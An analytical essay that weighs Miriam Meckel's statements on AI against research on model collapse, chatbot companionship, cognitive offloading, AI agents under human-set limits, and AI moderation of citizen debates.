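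When language models train on text from earlier models, unusual expressions can disappear even if each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. If an expression occurs in one of every 1,000 texts, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it, and no later model can then learn it. If each generation trains on 1,000 texts from its predecessor, the chance that the expression has vanished by the fifth sample is 73%. Common expressions survive, so the average text still looks normal.

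Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues found this loss of rare cases in real generative models (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, 2024). According to *Dream machine* (2026), the output had become noticeably uniform by the fifth or sixth generation, though the model still functioned. The popular version is that AI trains on its own output and gets stupider, which the essay calls useful but misleading.

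A quick reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), reports that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing them. In the calculation above, too, the expression cannot vanish if the original human texts stay in the training set. However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points to evidence that a model trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data can still end up worse than one trained only on real data.

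This distinction helps reconcile findings that seem to contradict each other. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress, but also a literature review suggesting that many catastrophic scenarios rest on unrealistic training setups. A model can stop improving without breaking down, although some researchers call both "collapse". *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can start model collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible, but it also lists accumulating real data among the ways to limit the damage.

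It is still unclear how much human data is needed to prevent model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* finds that human data can prevent it, but that small fixed shares are not enough and more is needed than earlier work implied. Its introduction also warns that fresh, high-quality human text will soon run out.

So Meckel's sentence is true because of the word "only", but it doesn't show that AI is consuming itself now. AI-written text has been spreading across the web for years, and the systems of November 2026 could still settle Kalai's two problems. They may still have lost rare words or minority dialects, where the damage would show first. Meckel also finds it "nice to think" that AI needs humans for original data. It probably does for dialect and gossip, but in mathematics a program like Lean can sort correct machine-written proofs from incorrect ones, and the correct ones are new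 data that no person had to write.

*Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes the closed loop of training from an open social loop, in which people and institutions choose which machine-made text to keep and repeat. If writers adopt the same suggested phrases and readers pick them up, a community's language can narrow even if nobody trains another model. Keeping old human texts in a data set wouldn't prevent that. The social loop matters more for a writer who worries about human thinking.

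### A friend who is never in a hurry

When Fischer De Santi suggested that ChatGPT had become a kind of best friend for many people, Meckel asked why people want to talk to a machine. She said it may be because machines are more patient than many people, always have time and don't judge. She took this as a sign that time pressure and expectations burden human relationships, a concern that goes back to her 2007 book. She said it would be "a real problem" if AI replaced those relationships, and mentioned extreme cases in which AI tools had prompted people to leave their partners or take their own lives.

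The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots. Gault (2026) reports on a survey by the polling company Gallup of more than 16,000 internet users aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In most countries, they tended to rate that companionship as middling.

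About 93% of the respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% were all among the 33% with AI companions, about 26% of respondents would have had both. So AI has not replaced human friendship altogether for at least roughly four in five companion users, though it may still take up time that they would otherwise have spent with friends.

Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers surveyed everyone only once, which they say cannot show whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether other circumstances explain the link. For example, a teenager who has just moved to a new town may be lonelier and may also talk to a chatbot more, without either causing the other. Lacking a trusted adult outside the family could be another such circumstance, since Gallup found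 in a related analysis that young people without one were more likely to have no friendships of any of the kinds it studied.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Their general well-being did not change measurably. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment, although only 442 participants answered the follow-up survey.

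Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so the study doesn't test AI friendship. But it does complicate Meckel's advice to see AI as "just a tool", because most of these people already used it that way and were still a little less lonely without it. Some said they had gone back to asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

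## Handing thinking and decisions to AI, 2024 to 2026

Meckel and Steinacker begin their 2024 book by warning that if knowledge of AI stays within a small elite, people could no longer know who or what decides for them, and could leave machines and their operators free to shape people's lives. The operators matter because the company that sells the subscription gains when users come to depend on a chatbot, while the chatbot itself gains nothing. Meckel's 2018 examples of the "incapacitation of thinking" were refrigerators and cars, but a chatbot can also write the argument its user was about to think through.

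The authors argue that AI must remain a tool that supports people, and they would have preferred to call it "enriched intelligence" or "machine usefulness". They also want the public to understand AI, and ada Learning sells training in this.

### Steam engine, GPS or climbing frame

The book predicts that AI systems will become steam engines of the mind, cognitive GPS systems "or simply" climbing frames for thinking, as if the images were interchangeable. All three are tools, so calling AI a tool doesn't help to choose between them, but they imply different effects on the user. A steam engine does the work of muscles, so it doesn't make miners stronger. A GPS gets drivers to their destination without their having to learn the route. A climbing frame leaves the climbing to the child, who gets stronger.

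Researchers can test this by taking the AI away and comparing its users with people who never had it. The users should do worse if AI works like a GPS and better if it works like a climbing frame.

The authors tell readers to take the first steps by gaining experience with AI. This experience trains people to use AI, but it may or may not train them to think.

Meckel told Fischer De Santi that she uses AI for research, for structuring her ideas and as a sparring partner that can reveal blind spots. She said it complements human thought, just as steam engines didn't replace train drivers but opened up new possibilities for them. The comparison is a poor one, because there were no train drivers before the steam engine, and the railways did replace many stagecoach drivers.

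### Less effort during the task

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task, such as remembering, calculating or composing, to an outside aid. Such aids are meant to save effort. Offloading harms users only if they fail to learn something they need or get worse at something they could already do.

The best-known study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), mainly measured effort. Its 54 participants wrote essays over three sessions with a chatbot, a search engine or no tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The chatbot users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the scalp are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote them, which is unsurprising given that they left much of the writing to software.

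The researchers call the effect "cognitive debt", which implies harm that appears later. Only their fourth session could test this. Eighteen participants returned for it and switched conditions. Those who had used the chatbot now wrote unaided and showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands. TIME reported that connectivity increased in those who had first written unaided and were then given ChatGPT.

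Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comment on*, a response to the study, that a design like this needs about 159 participants. Participants in the fourth session were also returning to topics they had written about before, and no group kept the same tool for comparison. The study's paper gives opposite accounts of which group quoted its essays more accurately in that session. In the earlier sessions, people who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people without tools, which doesn't fit the idea that every outside aid adds to the debt. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reports scientists' warnings against reading too much into the experiment.

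*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) draws on 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more. These are people's own accounts of their effort. Less checking can also be sensible, as when AI shortens a routine e-mail. To show harm, the researchers would have needed to count the errors missed by users who trusted the AI.

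### Worse results without the AI

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how pupils who had practised with AI did in an exam without it. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. Some practised with textbooks and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a tutoring version. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the tutoring version used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

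During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised pupils' results by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as pupils without AI, KQED reports.

So the ordinary chatbot worked like a GPS, although the pupils who used it learned less of a new topic rather than losing an ability they already had. The tutoring version prevented that harm, but it did not work like a climbing frame, because pupils did much better during practice and still ended up no better at mathematics. It combined hints with teachers' input, so the trial can't show which of them protected the pupils.

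Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5 and then on three more without it. The AI group solved 57% of the last three and the others 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and weak participants with the AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In the second trial, the researchers corrected this by testing everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six. In the third, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% for the AI group and 89% for the others.

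The researchers also conclude that AI makes people give up sooner, because the AI group skipped more of the final problems. The evidence for this is weaker. In the second trial the difference could have been due to chance, and participants were paid the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it. Some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed that their assistant was removed without warning.

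The second trial also shows how results varied with the way people used the AI.

| Use of AI during practice | Participants | Solved afterwards without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who had no AI. However, participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may already have been keener to learn.

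Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed that choice in *Borrowed or kept?* by randomly assigning 900 people to one of three ways of writing an essay, for instance on whether cities should ban private cars from their centres. One group had to submit a position and an outline before the AI became available, then record at least one disagreement with it and rewrite the text in their own words. Another group was told to use the AI's text with minimal changes, and the third had no AI. Everyone wrote a second essay without AI 15 to 20 minutes later.

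Raters who didn't know which group an essay came from scored the copiers' reasoning 0.38 points lower on a seven-point scale than that of people without AI. The effect was small, with the average copier scoring lower than about 61% of the group without AI. People who had drafted first did not score below the group without AI. The copying was deliberately extreme, though, because the copiers were told not to edit, an instruction few people get outside a laboratory. The analysis also left out 241 of the 900 participants, including 69 in the group without AI who seemed to have used it anyway. The result held when the researchers included everyone and estimated the missing scores.

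### The evidence for lasting loss

All these trials tested people soon after they had used AI, so they can't show how long the effect lasts. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, summarises a longer-term analysis of 3.2 million exchanges between students and tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve for them, and they did worse on that kind of material in later supervised tests. The harm lasted, but again it came from not learning something in the first place.

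Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues came closer to measuring the loss of an existing skill in a 2025 study of experienced doctors in Poland. Before their clinics introduced an AI aid, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After the aid was introduced, the rate in colonoscopies they performed without it was 22.4%. The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed.

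A little evidence supports the climbing frame. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, a 2026 pilot, students prepared one case with a purpose-built chatbot and another without it. They did better in written preparation and in discussion when they used the chatbot. In a later memory test, they averaged 1.7 out of 2 points on the case prepared with the chatbot and 1.5 on the other, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

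Meckel's use of AI as a sparring partner resembles the safer ways of using it, provided that she forms her own view before she asks. Using it to structure her ideas looks riskier, because the protected group in *Borrowed or kept?* had to write their outlines alone. The risk is probably smaller for a professor with decades of writing behind her than for a student who has never had to organise an argument.

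Offloading can also harm someone other than the user. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey, which the researchers wrote up in a draft called "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching". Alp Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish mathematics trial, suspects that teachers used AI to produce lesson plans and homework with very little input of their own. If so, pupils got worse lessons because their teachers put less effort into preparing them.

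### Agents and the human final say

Meckel told Fischer De Santi that AI agents would eventually carry out whole sequences of tasks, such as booking trips, shopping and managing projects. She mentioned start-ups where a handful of employees each lead a team of agents, and expected such collaboration to "permeate everything". Agents that shop and send e-mail for their users have since gone on sale. In the 2024 book, she and Steinacker imagine an assistant that organises the day so well that people have more time to play the trombone or perfect their sourdough.

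Control matters more here than the loss of skill, since few people want to stay good at comparing flights. An agent that books a trip has to weigh a cheap ticket against a tight connection, and a quiet hotel against a central one. Its user can state preferences in advance, but only those they think of. They may never learn which alternatives the agent rejected.

Asked for the most important rule in a global AI law, Meckel said that "AI must never decide what AI is permitted to decide about". The book had discussed the more modest question of how people could continue to have a say in when, how and where AI is used. Her rule doesn't specify how much AI may decide. A company can let an agent spend up to 10,000 euros without asking, as long as a person set that limit and the agent can't raise it. The rule is practical because engineers can store the limit where the agent has no access to it.

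The rule is harder to apply to teams of agents. An agent that manages a project gives parts of the work to other agents, and so decides what they may decide. Taken literally, the rule would forbid much of the work in the start-ups Meckel describes. It could still work if every agent had to stay within the limits a person had set for the whole team, and could never give another agent more authority than it had itself.

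When Fischer De Santi asked for an example of how AI can disenfranchise people, Meckel cited an e-mail to US federal employees. By her account, Elon Musk's "Department of Government Efficiency" ordered millions of them to explain within hours why their jobs should continue to exist, and AI then evaluated who could stay. The government's personnel office sent the e-mail on Saturday, 22 February 2025, and gave employees until the end of Monday to list about five things they had done in the previous week. Musk wrote on X that failure to reply would count as resignation, but on Monday the personnel office told agencies that replies were voluntary.

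NBC News reported that day, citing unnamed sources, that a language model would assess the replies to determine whether people's work was necessary. The report is evidence of a plan, but there appears to be no public evidence that anyone lost their job because of a model's assessment. Meckel therefore presents as fact something that may never have happened.

Even in her version, people had decided that AI should judge the replies, so the example doesn't break her rule. It does break the principle that humans must have the final say, which Meckel says many legal systems, including Switzerland's, require. Swiss data protection law requires less. An organisation must generally inform people of a fully automated decision that seriously affects them and let a human review it on request, with exceptions such as when the person has explicitly consented.

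Meckel calls the procedure undignified, and dubious given the current state of AI. The second objection weakens as AI improves. Siepmann's column *Roboter-Republik* (2026) quotes a better reason for giving humans the final say, from a 1979 IBM manual. According to the manual, a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. However accurate the software becomes, a dismissed employee can demand reasons from an official, who may have to defend them in court.

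But the final say can become a formality. At two minutes per reply, a hundred officials could review a million replies in about eight weeks, so human review would have been feasible. If a model's recommendation were already on the screen, however, many officials would probably approve it in seconds. Lee and colleagues' survey suggests that those who trusted the model most would examine its recommendations least. To really decide, officials need time, access to the original reply and the freedom to overrule the recommendation without having to justify doing so.

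### AI in citizens' debates

In *KI als Chance für eine bessere und transparentere Demokratie*, a Deutschlandfunk interview broadcast on 15 November 2026, Meckel said that people already use AI for manipulation, but that it could also bind citizens more closely to democracy and might make democracy more accessible, direct and pragmatic. According to the broadcaster's summary, the benefit depends on "the right conditions".

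Her earlier statements suggest some of these conditions. One is that humans have the final say. Another follows from a question in the 2024 book, where she and Steinacker imagine AI that analyses public debate and gives an accurate picture of a society's mood at any moment. They ask whether this would lead to a more nuanced conversation or to a struggle over the signals the AI evaluates. If a council acted on such a picture, a lobby group would have a reason to flood the debate with thousands of machine-written comments, so the organisers would have to check that each participant is a real person who takes part only once.

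Meckel is preparing AI-moderated citizen dialogues at the Thomas Mann House. A 2022 paper that VATMH lists among her publications reports a survey in four countries on whether people would accept an automated voting system. The dialogues are less radical than such a system because citizens and their representatives still make the decision, but whoever summarises a debate can influence its outcome.

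Suppose 200 residents discuss banning cars from a city centre. Ninety support the ban, 60 oppose any ban, and 50 would accept one only if delivery vans were exempt. An AI moderator could report that most residents (140) would accept some form of ban, or that most (110) reject the ban as proposed. Both summaries are accurate, but a council might act differently on each.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published the most relevant experiment in *Science* in 2024. Their AI system read the opinions of people in small groups in Britain, drafted a statement for each group, and revised it after the participants criticised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators more often than not, and the groups were less divided afterwards. This supports Meckel's hopes for moderation, though no council or lobby had anything to gain from the wording in this research project.

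Spielkamp (2026) is more pessimistic in *KI und Demokratie*, arguing that even everyday use of AI influences users, and therefore democracy. A 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues somewhat supports this, because people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted towards the views in its suggestions. So less division after a debate isn't necessarily a good sign, since participants may all have moved towards the moderator's wording rather than understood one another better.

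Chatbots can also get much simpler political questions wrong, such as when a polling station opens. If 14% of a chatbot's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and the errors were independent, a voter who asked three such questions would have a 36% chance of getting at least one bad answer. That would be a serious objection to the claim that AI makes democracy more accessible, because the people who most need help with voting are probably the least likely to notice a mistake.

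Such errors matter less for moderation, since a moderator works from what participants have just said and doesn't need to know a polling station's opening hours. But a summary of what 200 residents think is harder to check than opening hours, which a voter can confirm with the election office. The residents themselves would have to review the summary and correct it before the council saw it.
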